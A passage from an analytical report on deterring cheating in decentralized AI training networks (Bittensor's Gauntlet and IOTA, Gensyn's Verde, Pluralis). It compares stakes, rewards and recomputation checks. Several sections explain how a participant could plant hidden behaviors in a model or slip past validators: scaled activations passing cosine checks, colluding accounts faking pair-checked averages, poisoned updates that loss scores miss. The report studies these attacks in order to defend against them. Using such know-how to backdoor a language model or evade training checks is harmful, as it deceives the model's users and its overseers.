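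Shavell also considers compulsory insurance. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm faces an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of coverage, they pay a premium of $5,000 and bear more of the cost of their activity. This works well if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, but otherwise coverage tends to make them less careful. An insurer of anonymous stage peers would have as much trouble spotting dishonest work as the network does, and any payout for a slashed stake would spare the attacker the penalty.

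The threat of prison can deter people who aren't afraid of losing their assets, which is one reason Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies. That threat is weak if nobody knows who controls an account.

### Penalties that arrive too late

Some attackers leave before the network can punish them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are never caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A larger stake makes a peer better able to pay, but the network cannot take the stake once the peer has withdrawn it.

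Delay matters less with sabotage because the damage shows up in the loss while the run is still going. Organizers can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model, at intervals and restart from the last good one. If they save every six hours and notice a crude attack at once, they lose at most six hours of work. They can restore the model without knowing who attacked it, but they must identify the attacker before they can slash anyone. Slow sabotage is harder to undo because several checkpoints may already contain the damage by the time the loss looks wrong.

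A planted behavior may not show up in the loss, so the organizers may see no reason to restore an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the network releases the model when training ends and returns the stakes ten weeks later, and a user discovers the behavior a year after the release. By then, the attacker has had the $10,000 stake back for almost ten months. If people have downloaded the model, the organizers also cannot recall every copy.

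The network could hold the stakes for longer. At 10 percent a year, a two-year lock would cost each honest peer about $2,000 in lost interest on a $10,000 stake. The longer lock would help only if investigators could trace the planted behavior to a particular peer, which would require detailed records of how that peer's layers changed during training. If they had a one in ten chance of tracing an attack that went unnoticed during training, the expected penalty would rise only from about $3,900 to $4,500.

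### Attackers who mind getting caught

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) studies attackers who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. Its setting is secure computation, in which people who distrust each other compute a joint result without revealing their private data. Protocols that could withstand any kind of attacker were usually too slow to use, so the paper defines a weaker guarantee. Under it, honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, the deterrence factor.

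In Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, one participant prepares two scrambled versions of the computation, and the other opens one at random to check it. If one version is dishonest, the check exposes it half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten versions, ε is 9/10. An attacker who escapes detection can still learn private data or change the result. The guarantee therefore deters only people who have something to lose from discovery, and Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies and politicians who would be seriously harmed by the embarrassment. Their definition also requires that the protocol never accuse an honest participant. A check on a stage peer fails this requirement if it can flag a rounding difference as fraud.

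A saboteur with a disposable account has no reputation to protect, and one acting in protest may even want the attention. But a planter cares about getting caught before release, because discovery destroys the outside gain. In the example with 1,000 periods and a B of $1 million, the risk of discovery lowers the planter's expected gain by about $390,000, a hundred times the expected loss of the stake. The planter still has a 61 percent chance of gaining $1 million, so would go ahead.

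### Where penalties still help

Penalties can keep out attackers with little money. An attacker has to put up $10,000, even though the expected loss is only $3,900, which should stop most pranksters and some protesters. An attack with eight accounts at one stage, as in the earlier example, would tie up $80,000. This is a minor obstacle for a government or a well-funded company, since tying up that much for ten weeks costs only about $1,500 in lost interest if nobody proves a fault.

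Slashing also makes honest participants more expensive to bribe. Budish and colleagues describe an argument by Deb and colleagues that, without slashing, people may accept a small bribe to help with an attack that makes their own holdings worthless. Each person gets the bribe only by taking part, but suffers from the collapse either way. Targeted slashing adds a loss that a person can avoid by refusing. In the running example, an attacker would have to offer a peer at least $3,900 to cover the risk to its stake, whether the aim was sabotage or a planted behavior.

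An attacker whose first attempt fails has to put up another stake, which works well against crude sabotage. Suppose each attack delays the run by six hours, and the organizers identify the culprit and confiscate $10,000 every time. Delaying the run by 40 days would take 160 attacks and cost the saboteur $1.6 million. If the organizers cannot identify the culprit, the saboteur can use the same stake again. But an attacker trying to plant a behavior needs to succeed only once. With a 61 percent chance of success per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying loses about $6,500 in stakes on average before the first success.

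The network can use confiscated stakes to reward informers. When the model's quality visibly falls, people already have a reason to look for a saboteur, and a reward encourages them to collect proof. A reward may also persuade one of several partners to betray the others. If five people expect to share $30,000 from a planted behavior, a $10,000 reward exceeds each person's $6,000 share. But if searching a model for hidden behaviors costs $50,000, a share of one $10,000 stake will not pay for the search. Rewards can also weaken the penalty. If informers receive half of a confiscated stake, a saboteur who has finished the attack can use a second account to report the first and recover $5,000 of a $10,000 stake.

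Confiscated stakes could also pay for repairs. If 330 peers repeat six hours of work at 30 cents an hour each, the cost is about $600, so a $10,000 stake would cover the damage from brief sabotage many times over. The cost of a planted behavior falls mainly on people who use the model after its release. If the behavior causes them $1 million of harm, a $10,000 stake would cover 1 percent of it, or none if the network had already returned the stake.

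## Bittensor: rewards withheld and peers rated

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in newly issued tokens for AI-related work. It divides the work among subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. Two of them train language models on strangers' computers. Subnet 3 uses data parallelism, so each miner trains a whole model, while Subnet 9 runs IOTA, the pipeline network that Quinque and colleagues designed. Both deter cheating mainly by paying less to miners with poor scores.

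### How the chain pays and removes people

The chain issues new tokens, called emissions, and splits them among the subnets. Each subnet's share goes to its miners, validators and owner. Validators score the miners and post the scores on the chain, and a miner's pay depends on its score.

A miner joins by paying a nonrefundable registration fee, which rises with demand. A subnet has a limited number of places. Once they are full, each newcomer displaces the lowest-earning miner, except that recent arrivals are immune for a period. A displaced miner can return by paying the fee again. This fee is the charge for a new name that Friedman and Resnick analyzed. If registration costs $50, a miner displaced for cheating loses at least $50, and so does an honest miner displaced because its machine is slow.

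Validators must also stake tokens. A protocol called Yuma consensus combines their scores, weighted by stake. Suppose three validators hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Yuma consensus accepts the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, so it cuts the 0.9 to 0.2. The third validator then earns less because its score differed from the majority's.

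*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes this stake as tokens "placed at risk" and mentions penalties for dishonest or faulty validators. It does not describe any confiscation, and Yuma consensus has no slashing rule. A validator who scores badly earns less but can still withdraw its stake, so the tokens are at risk mainly because their price can fall.

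Miners on the two training subnets risk even less. Subnet designers can add their own collateral contracts, and some subnets that rent out computing power have done so. But Lidin and colleagues describe no miner deposit on Subnet 3, and neither does *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, the current rules for IOTA published by its developer, Macrocosmos. Macrocosmos also runs a subnet where miners compete to write the best program for a set problem. According to the company's *Subnet 1 Apex*, validators there need at least 35,000 of the subnet's own tokens staked, while miners pay a submission fee in some competitions. The fee discourages careless entries, but miners pay it whether or not they cheat.

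### Gauntlet: rating updates to a whole model

Subnet 3 uses a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin and colleagues designed. In each round, every peer trains the model for a while and submits a pseudo-gradient, Δ, which is the change it proposes to the model's parameters, θ. A validator tries out the change on a sample of data, D, and measures how much it lowers the loss:

LossScore = loss(θ, D) − loss(θ − βΔ, D).

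The factor β scales the change down, because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.998, the peer scores 0.002. If a damaging update raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.100, the peer scores −0.1.

These scores vary from round to round, even for a peer whose behavior doesn't change. The validators also lack the time to test every peer each round. In the first large run they compared five peers per round, so they would test each peer in a group of 25 about once every five rounds. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers it has just tested and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a system that works much like chess ratings. A peer's rating rises when it ranks above the others and falls when it ranks below them.

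A rating based only on loss would also reward copying. Peers post their updates where everyone can read them, so a lazy peer could submit someone else's update as its own, or one owner could register twice and submit the same update from both accounts. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the data in every round. The validator checks whether the peer's update helps more on that portion than on random data, and records the answer in a running average, μ:

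μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data).

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps less, and γ controls how slowly the average changes. With γ = 0.9, a peer that starts at zero and always passes reaches 0.65 after ten tests. A copied update has no connection to the copier's assigned data, so it passes about half the time and μ stays near zero. The copier's final score is μ multiplied by its rating, so it also stays near zero.

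Since only the sign counts, a copier might still pass by taking another peer's update and adding a little training on its own data. Lidin and colleagues do not simulate such a peer.

The validators also run less compute-intensive checks on a larger group of peers. A peer fails if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model is more than about three update steps away from the validator's. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures would cut it to 24 percent of its value, for example from 0.8 to 0.19. With γ = 0.9, ten passed tests would then bring it back above 0.7.

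Gauntlet then subtracts the lowest score from each score and squares the results before dividing the rewards. If scores above that minimum are proportional to computing power, ten graphics cards behind one account score 10, which counts as 100, while the same cards split among ten accounts score 1 each and count for 10 in total. This gives owners a reason not to split their hardware among Sybil identities.

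Only the 15 highest-scoring peers affect the model, each with a weight of one fifteenth. An attacker therefore has to earn a place by submitting useful updates, and loses future pay if the validators later lower its score. This gives a peer that only wants tokens a reason to keep its good standing, but a saboteur may need the place only once to damage the model.

### What Gauntlet's two runs tested

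Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds, with real token payments and registration open to anyone. The model scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the same as a conventionally trained model of its size. Its loss fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewards led people to process more data or tune their training.

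They also simulated three peers: one that processed twice the usual amount of data, a normal one, and one that paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The ratings soon ranked them in the right order. This supports the claim that Gauntlet rewards useful work and detects peers that fall behind, but none of the three was trying to damage the model or hide something in it.

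*Covenant-72B* applied the same system to a much larger model, which trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At least 70 peers contributed. In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs included, out of a maximum of 20. The organizers deliberately kept more peers active than they needed, to replace any who dropped out, so the gap does not measure cheating. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. So a network of unvetted peers can produce a competent large model, at least when the hardware requirement is this high. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of one such peer at about $50 an hour, or $8,400 a week, which would deter most pranksters even without a deposit.

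Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behavior, and that a peer may send a single harmful update before the validators can lower its score. They rescale every peer's contribution to the same size so that one huge update can't dominate the average. *Covenant-72B* scales updates relative to their median size for the same reason. Rescaling limits how far one peer can move the model, but the peer can still choose the direction of its update.

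A peer trying to plant a hidden behavior could train on its assigned data and add some examples of that behavior. If the update still lowered the loss on ordinary text, Gauntlet would reward it. Validation loss barely changed in Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline attack, which suggests that a score based on loss is poorly suited to finding this kind of attacker.

Subnet 3 is also less decentralized than its open registration suggests. In the system Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the most stake supplies both the list of top peers and the saved model that newcomers start from. They say later versions could decentralize both.

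### Why a loss score does not work for one stage

Gauntlet can test a peer's update because the update covers the whole model. A peer in a pipeline updates only its own layers, and it can do harm without changing them.

In the toy pipeline described earlier, the peer at stage two sent 2 instead of 1 but left its own weight at 1, and the three honest peers changed weights that were already correct. A validator could apply each peer's change to the original model separately and calculate a loss score:

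| Peer | Weight after the bad batch | Loss with only this change | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one (honest) | 0.9 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Stage two (dishonest) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage three (honest) | 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Stage four (honest) | 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The dishonest peer gets the best score. A network that paid by loss score would reward it and punish everyone it had misled.

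Calculating these scores also poses practical problems. The validator needs all four stages from the same moment, so it must store the whole model or borrow the other peers' machines. The copies of a stage also drift apart between merges. In an earlier system that let peers' models partly diverge, Lidin and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a difference in loss came from a peer's work or from the divergence. IOTA's first design had validators repeat the miner's work instead of using loss scores.

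### Rerunning one miner's stage

A central program called the orchestrator coordinates training on IOTA. When a miner registers, the orchestrator assigns it a stage. The miner waits for the next full synchronization, copies the current parameters from the other miners at that stage, and starts processing batches. Once enough miners have finished a minimum number of batches, the orchestrator signals them to merge their parameters.

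In the original design, a validator secretly picks a miner at random, starts from the same parameters, and reruns the miner's forward and backward passes until the next full synchronization. Miners upload their activations to shared storage, so the validator can use the same inputs as the miner. An honest miner should therefore pass even if its predecessor sent it bad activations.

The validator compares its own results, a, with the miner's, b, by cosine similarity:

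cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated, as when a free rider sends random numbers. Small rounding differences barely affect it, so honest miners with different hardware can pass. But it ignores overall size, so a miner that doubles every activation still gets a 1, even though a doubled activation caused the damage in the toy pipeline. If validators accept anything above 0.99, a miner can also pass with an error that is at right angles to the correct output and about a seventh as large.

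Macrocosmos' launch-era guide, *Subnet 9 Validating*, says the validator also compares parameters at the end of the rerun. This should help against a miner who gradually alters its own layers to plant a behavior, because the validator reproduces the parameter updates too. But small changes could stay within the tolerance. And if nobody checks the miner when it makes a change, the altered parameters go into the merge, and the next validator starts from the merged version as if it were correct.

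### What a miner loses by failing the rerun

In the design by Quinque and colleagues, a miner that passes banks a score for the backward passes it processed during the check. Each score keeps its full value for a fixed time and then drops to zero. The miner's total is

I = Σ Sₙ × wₙ,

where Sₙ is the number of passes in check n, and wₙ is 1 until the score expires and 0 afterward. Suppose scores last ten hours and a miner has passed six checks in that time, with 500 passes in each. Its total is 3,000. If it passes a seventh, the total rises to 3,500. If it fails, the total stays at 3,000 until the older scores expire. The formula has no deduction for a failed check, so the miner loses only the 500 points it would have gained.

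This can still deter a free rider, because only checked work earns a score. Suppose a miner earns $7 per period on average and could save $5 by skipping the work. If validators check one period in 20, each checked period has to provide 20 periods' worth of pay, or $140. With a detection power of 0.9, cheating in one period costs the miner an average of

0.05 × 0.9 × $140 = $6.30,

which is more than the $5 it saves. The audit probability cancels out, because rarer checks make each one worth more. What matters is whether the average pay, multiplied by the detection power, exceeds the savings from cheating. In this example, a detection power of about 71 percent is enough, without any stake.

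The same rule is very weak against an attacker when each check has only a 1% chance of exposing the corruption. The attacker loses an average of 7 cents per period, or $70 over the 1,000 periods in the earlier example, compared with about $3,900 under that example's $10,000 stake. Under IOTA's formula, the attacker also stays in the network after failing a check, unless someone removes it.

Rare checks make honest miners' pay less steady. According to the launch guide, rerunning one miner's work could take up to an hour. At that rate, five validators would check each of 50 miners about once every ten hours. Longer-lasting scores would make payments steadier, but Quinque and colleagues point out that such scores would also keep bad miners on the network for longer. Their simulations suggested that the network would need to synchronize several times an hour to keep each score's lifetime below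 ten hours.

### Checking the merge in pairs

Miners at the same stage also have to average their parameters, and a dishonest miner could falsify the average. IOTA's design assigns every pair of miners at a stage one section of the parameters. Both miners download that section from everyone at the stage, average it and upload the result. If both did it correctly, their results match.

With 50 miners there are 1,225 pairs, so the parameters are split into 1,225 sections, one for each pair, and each miner computes the average for 49 of them. Quinque and colleagues simulated 50 miners, ten of them deceptive. A chart of which pairs agreed made the ten easy to spot, because each disagreed with all 40 honest miners, while honest miners disagreed only with the deceptive ones. With only two miners at a stage, a mismatch would not show which of them had cheated.

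The duplication also protects the merge when miners fail. A section is lost only if both members of its pair are faulty. With k faulty miners out of N, the share of sections that survive is

1 − k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

With ten faulty miners out of 50, 96.3 percent of the sections survive. The paper's formula for this percentage gives 3.7 percent, the share lost, but its graph and text correctly use the share that survives.

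Quinque and colleagues argue that miners cannot collude because each knows only its own sections. This doesn't hold if one person controls several accounts. Any two accounts share exactly one section, and their owner can find it by comparing the accounts' lists of sections. The owner can upload the same false average from both, so the results will match. In the earlier example of eight accounts beside seven honest peers, the attacker would control both copies of 28 of the 105 sections, or about 27 percent of the stage's parameters.

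The check also covers only the averaging. A miner that uploads corrupted parameters but averages everyone's uploads correctly will agree with every honest partner, because their averages all include the same corrupted numbers. Quinque and colleagues mention that the network could replace the simple average with one less sensitive to outliers.

### Trust in the orchestrator

The orchestrator assigns the stages, decides when to merge and routes the data. At launch it also pooled the validators' scores. Each validator submitted the results of its own checks, downloaded the combined scores for all miners and posted those on the chain. According to the launch guide, this "guarantees that validators agree with each other".

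That agreement removes much of the protection Yuma consensus is supposed to provide. Yuma consensus detects validators whose scores differ from the majority's, but validators who all copy their scores from the orchestrator will never differ. If the orchestrator had a bug or someone broke into it, every validator would post the same wrong scores. Miners and outside investors therefore have to trust whoever runs the orchestrator, however widely the validators' stake is spread.

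Central control has advantages too. An orchestrator that sees all the traffic can give validators the inputs they need for a rerun, which would be difficult in a network where peers know only their neighbors. It can also remove an attacker immediately, without waiting for a vote.

### IOTA's current rules

Macrocosmos has since changed how IOTA scores miners. It says validators now score the activations from the forward pass and do not score the backward pass. They check whether a miner's activations are consistent over time, agree with those of other miners at the same stage, and have the energy and structure that real training produces. They also look for repetition and other signs of faked work.

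The energy check could catch a miner that doubles its activations, which cosine similarity alone would miss. But a miner can now send correct activations forward and corrupted gradients back to earlier stages without directly affecting its score. Agreement with other miners is a weaker test when one attacker runs most of the accounts at a stage. It may also miss a miner that planted altered parameters if merging has already spread them to the others.

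The network adds up each miner's scores over roughly the past day. A miner's share of the subnet's emissions is then

weight = (S / total S) × (1 − b) × w × a,

where S is the miner's score, total S is the sum for all miners in the training run, and b is the fraction of the run's rewards that the network withholds from miners. The run's share of the emissions is w, and a is the fraction of the scoring period in which it was active. If a miner has 300 points out of 10,000, the network withholds 20 percent, and the run gets half the emissions and was active throughout, the weight is 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.2 percent. The people running the network can also raise or lower an individual miner's score with a multiplier.

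A miner with a low score is paid less but is not necessarily removed. Each run can remove no miners, a fixed number of the lowest scorers, or every miner at or below a certain score. Miners still downloading the model are exempt. The network also skips a round of removals if it would leave a stage with too few miners to function. This keeps the run going, but it may also keep several dishonest miners at a small stage.

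A removed miner loses its place and the future income that came with it. Its scores from the past day would also have counted for another 12 hours on average, so a miner earning $20 a day loses about $10 for work it has already done. The network can also ban an owner, which removes all of that owner's miners at once and blocks pending registrations. This is a much larger penalty for someone with many machines, as long as the network knows which accounts belong to them.

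The design paper also proposed CLASP, a method for judging miners by the losses of the batches they helped process. CLASP was not in the first release, and the launch guide described it as coming "soon". The current rules still do not mention any score based on loss.

### Who supplied the computers for Orion-100B

IOTA's first public test opened in June 2025 and collapsed almost immediately under overload and adversarial attacks, according to Cruz, who works on the project at Macrocosmos. Anyone could join, and the plan was to train a 15-billion-parameter model split into five stages. Cruz does not say what the attackers did or whether they wanted to gain tokens or cause damage. The episode therefore shows that open pipelines attract attackers, but it gives little evidence about which penalties would have stopped them.

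The team then spent months running more than 700 controlled experiments on a smaller model with three stages. In 2026 it trained Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 stages with three copies of each, on 48 graphics cards in five data centers in the United States. The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens of text before the team stopped it to save money. Cruz reports that the model trained at about 65 percent of the speed of machines connected in one data center.

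The project obtained the cards for those computers from several providers, not from strangers, at prices as low as $1.25 an hour each. At that rate, the whole run would have cost about $2,900. Macrocosmos' *Auditor Payout System* describes a public record of how the company chooses machines for some IOTA runs, including the prices it pays and the alternatives it rejects. Outsiders can use the record to check the purchases, but it does not show whether the machines did honest work.

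Orion-100B is therefore evidence that a pipeline of this size can work over the internet, but it did not test whether withheld rewards can control dishonest miners. Cruz lists participation by untrusted outsiders as a later step for the project. Outsiders can already join a separate run through an app called Train at Home, which pays people for connecting their own hardware, according to Macrocosmos' *TAH User Guide*. Cruz describes it as a working demonstration that needs more development before it can train large models with acceptable speed and results.

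## Gensyn's refereed recomputation and Pluralis's ownership shares

IOTA's validators accept a miner's work if it is close enough to their own. This test may be fair when only the miner's next payment is at risk, but failing it is weak evidence for confiscating a deposit, because an honest miner with unusual hardware can also fail. Gensyn, a company that set out to build a market for machine-learning work, has designed a way to find the exact calculation that a dishonest participant got wrong. Pluralis has thought more about the reward, and wants contributors to own part of the model they train, which would also give them something to lose.

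### Settling a dispute with one calculation

Gensyn's method adapts an older idea called refereed delegation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a client who cannot train a model alone and gives the same job to two or more providers. If the providers return the same result, the client accepts it. If the results differ, a referee finds out who was wrong. The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be. The referee redoes only a tiny part of the job, so the client can act as the referee.

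The guarantee fails if every provider is dishonest. Two providers who return the same wrong result never cause a dispute. If they return different wrong results, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's result.

A cryptographic proof would protect the client even with a single provider, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Arun and colleagues report that proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes for a model with only 125 million parameters.

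To see how a dispute works, suppose Alice and Bob each train the same model for 8,000 steps, and Bob cheats. Both save a checkpoint every 400 steps and compute its hash. Bob cannot later change a checkpoint without changing its hash, so sending the hash commits him to that checkpoint.

Their final hashes differ, so each sends the referee all 20. The hashes match up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200, so the runs diverged between those steps. Alice and Bob go back to their checkpoints at step 4,800 and rerun the next 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. The new hashes first differ at step 5,060. They then rerun steps 5,041 to 5,060, hash the model after each one, and find the first mismatch at step 5,047.

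Each of them has now rerun 420 steps, about 5 percent of the job. With 100 checkpoints at each level instead of 20, they would rerun only about 1 percent, but Arun and colleagues estimate that storage for an 8-billion-parameter model would grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Hashing the model after every step of the original run would locate the disputed step immediately, but one hash of a model that size takes about 15 seconds, which adds up to 33 hours over 8,000 steps.

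A single training step is still too much work for the referee, so Alice and Bob break it down further. The step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, across the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update. Alice and Bob rerun step 5,047 and record each operation's type, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. They hash each record, and the referee looks for the first hash that differs.

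Bob might try to hide the cheating by sending a false list of records at this point. The design prevents this by building each checkpoint's hash from the records of the step that produced it. The providers combine the records in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The referee can combine Bob's list in the same way and check whether it produces the hash he already sent for step 5,047.

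Suppose the lists first differ at operation 612. What the referee does next depends on what Alice and Bob disagree about:

- If they disagree about which operation belongs there or where its inputs come from, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input from the last checkpoint they both accepted, the referee asks them to show that it is part of that checkpoint. Only the honest provider can do so. If the input came from an earlier operation, the referee checks that operation's output, which both have already agreed on.
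- If they disagree only about the output, the referee performs the operation. For example, both may say that it multiplies the list (1, 2) by the list (3, 4), with Alice claiming the answer is 11 and Bob claiming it is 12. The referee calculates 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, so Bob was wrong.

Real operations involve far more numbers, but even the largest one in a typical language model splits into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that settling the dispute this way takes the referee about a hundredth of the computation and communication needed to rerun the whole step. Gensyn suggests in *Verde*, its summary of the paper, that the referee could be a jury of verifiers or a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

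### Why honest computers disagree

This procedure works only if two honest providers get exactly the same numbers, but ordinary graphics cards often produce different ones. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

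A graphics card splits a long sum among many processors, and different cards split it differently, so they can round the result differently. Even a difference in the last digit produces a completely different hash. Without further precautions, the referee would trace the dispute to an unintentional rounding difference and blame whichever provider's card rounded differently from the referee's own.

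Gensyn's RepOps library performs common operations in a fixed order on every card. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. RepOps lets a card compute the entries in any order, or many at once, but always adds the products within an entry in the same sequence. It also replaces functions such as exponentials and sines, which different cards may calculate slightly differently.

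Fixing the order leaves some processors idle. The benchmarks in *Verde* compare RepOps with the standard software for Nvidia cards:

| Model | Task | Graphics card | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
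| Llama, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Inference | A100, 80 GB | 98% |

With two providers on the larger A100-class hardware, training the 1-billion-parameter model takes about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. On the T4, it takes about 9.5 times as much. That is a large overhead, though still far smaller than that of a cryptographic proof. Home graphics cards may fall between these results. On an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, large matrix multiplications took 60 to 70 percent longer, but Arun and colleagues give no figure for training a whole model on it.

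These tests used 32-bit numbers, because graphics cards follow a common rounding standard more widely at 32 bits than at 16. Most large models train at lower precision to save memory and time. None of the test cards had enough memory to train the 8-billion-parameter model fully at 32 bits, so the table lists only fine-tuning for it.

### Evidence strong enough for slashing

A dispute ends with evidence that anyone can check. Both providers committed to the same operation and inputs, and one of them claimed an output that the operation doesn't produce. This is close to what Budish and colleagues require for slashing on a blockchain. If providers sign their hashes and their stakes stay locked until disputes are over, a smart contract could confiscate Bob's stake without anyone judging whether his error was large enough to matter.

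Exact comparison also removes the cheat's option of making a corruption too small to notice. If the second provider is honest, the detection power d is 1 for every period it recomputes. In the earlier example of a cheat that a check exposes only one time in a hundred, the penalty had to be $10,000. With exact comparison, it could be much smaller. Honest work takes 67 percent longer with RepOps on the A100, so a peer who skips it might save $8.35 a period instead of $5. At the same audit probability of one in 20, the penalty has to be

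$8.35 / (0.05 × 1) = $167.

That is a stake the owner of a gaming card might be willing to post. It would also make slow attacks on the model much riskier, because an attacker who had to corrupt 1,000 periods to plant a behavior would almost certainly get caught. But one who could do the damage in a single period would still escape 95 percent of the time. Even with a $10,000 stake, that attacker would lose only $500 on average, compared with $450 in the earlier example with ordinary checks.

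The second provider must also be independent of the first. If the network picks the second provider at random, an attacker who owns 10 percent of the accounts escapes about one check in ten, as in Zhang and Wang's protocol.

Hiring two providers for every job at least doubles the cost. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a possible extension in which one provider does all the training and another recomputes only one interval between two checkpoints. The blockchain would choose the interval at random, and the penalty for cheating would be far greater than the reward for the job, so a rational trainer would behave honestly.

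This makes sense for a free rider. Suppose a job costs $100 and has 20 intervals. A trainer who skips one interval saves $5 and faces a 5 percent chance of losing the stake, so a stake of just over $100 is enough to deter skipping. A trainer who skips all 20 always gets caught. But a trainer who can plant a behavior by adding extra data to one interval has a 95 percent chance of success, and may be willing to risk a much larger stake. The extension also brings back the verifier's dilemma for the second provider.

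Under exact comparison, a memory error that changes one digit during training can produce valid proof against the card's honest owner. Differences between software versions cause similar problems. Some releases of Gensyn's tool for reproducible inference, which uses a later version of RepOps, have changed the exact output of some operations. Gensyn therefore warns that a result from an older release may fail verification on the newest one and recommends checking it with the release that produced it. A slashing rule would have to name the exact version that everyone must run.

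The proof also covers only the job as the client specified it. Providers need the same starting parameters, training data, order of batches and random seeds. If the client's data would teach the model a hidden behavior, both providers will train that behavior into it by running the job correctly, and their hashes will match.

### Recomputing one stage of a live pipeline

To recompute a stage peer's work, a second provider would need the blocks of numbers that the peer's neighbors sent it, because those blocks aren't part of a dataset that everyone already has. The peer could also claim that it received different numbers. To settle such a claim, the sender and the receiver would both have to sign a hash of every block they exchange, and the network would have to keep the blocks themselves until the time for disputes had passed.

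Storage may be manageable. The activations and gradients entering one stage of a 7.5-billion-parameter model come to about 134 MB per text, by Snewin's figures. For 10,000 texts, that is 1.3 TB uncompressed, or 13 GB if Pluralis's hundredfold compression applies to both activations and gradients. The compression would also have to give identical results on every machine.

Changing membership is a harder problem. Node0, the system that Pluralis used to train this model on more than 1,700 consumer cards, shows how much honest copies of the same stage can differ. Snewin describes three peers who start averaging their gradients, each responsible for a third of the numbers. One disconnects partway through, so only two thirds of the numbers are averaged. A fourth peer arrives too late to take part and updates its layers from old parameters. In the live run, some peers averaged with only 10 percent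 of the others at their stage. Pluralis also let newcomers join with parameters up to five rounds out of date.

These failures were so frequent that Pluralis continued training instead of repeating each failed round, and used periodic averaging to limit the drift. A referee who compared two honest copies of a stage would find different parameters and outputs, even if every operation ran in a fixed order.

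A network could still check each peer against its history. The peer would commit to its parameters at the start of each period, and a log would record the batches it processed, what it received in each round of averaging and which peers dropped out. A second provider could start from the same parameters and repeat the work recorded in the log. This would also expose a peer who gradually alters its layers to plant a behavior. In Node0, separate computers called trainers carry the activations and gradients between stages, so they could keep such a log. The referee would then have to trust them.

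Arun and colleagues have not tested anything like this. Each provider in their experiments used a single graphics card, and they leave training across several cards to future work. They expect the same approach to apply, with rules for dividing each operation among the cards and for the order in which to combine the results. Gensyn has since addressed the use of several cards for inference. According to its documentation, a model of up to 72 billion parameters gives identical output no matter how many cards share its layers. But those cards are all in one machine, and inference has no backward pass or averaging between peers.

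So refereed recomputation could in principle cover one stage of a pipeline, but it would need a lot of extra record-keeping, and neither Arun and colleagues nor Gensyn's documentation demonstrates it on a live run. Disputes also take time to settle. If the referee proves an hour later that stage two sent false activations, the honest peers will already have trained on them, and the organizers will still have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

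### Gensyn's early staking plan and what it runs now

Gensyn planned to use stakes from the start. In Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022), a "solver" trains a model and saves checkpoints, and a "verifier" reruns parts of the training. Gensyn did not yet have RepOps, so it expected honest results to vary. Verifiers would repeat parts of the training with different random seeds to measure how much results normally varied, and the blockchain would accept any result within that range.

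A third group, the whistleblowers, would check the verifiers. A whistleblower who posted a deposit and won a challenge could collect money from the solver's and verifier's deposits. To give whistleblowers something to find, the protocol would occasionally force an error and pay a jackpot to whoever reported it. Gensyn expected whistleblowers to join when few others were looking and to leave when many were, so the audit probability would have depended on how profitable whistleblowing was.

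Gensyn now labels the *Litepaper* out of date and says it has since changed how it audits work. It still planned to use stakes when it announced the sale of its token, which was to coordinate "payments, staking & security, and governance" (Gensyn, 2025). According to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, the main network opened on April 22, 2026, and the token launched a week later. The same page listed products for auditable training as a goal for the third quarter.

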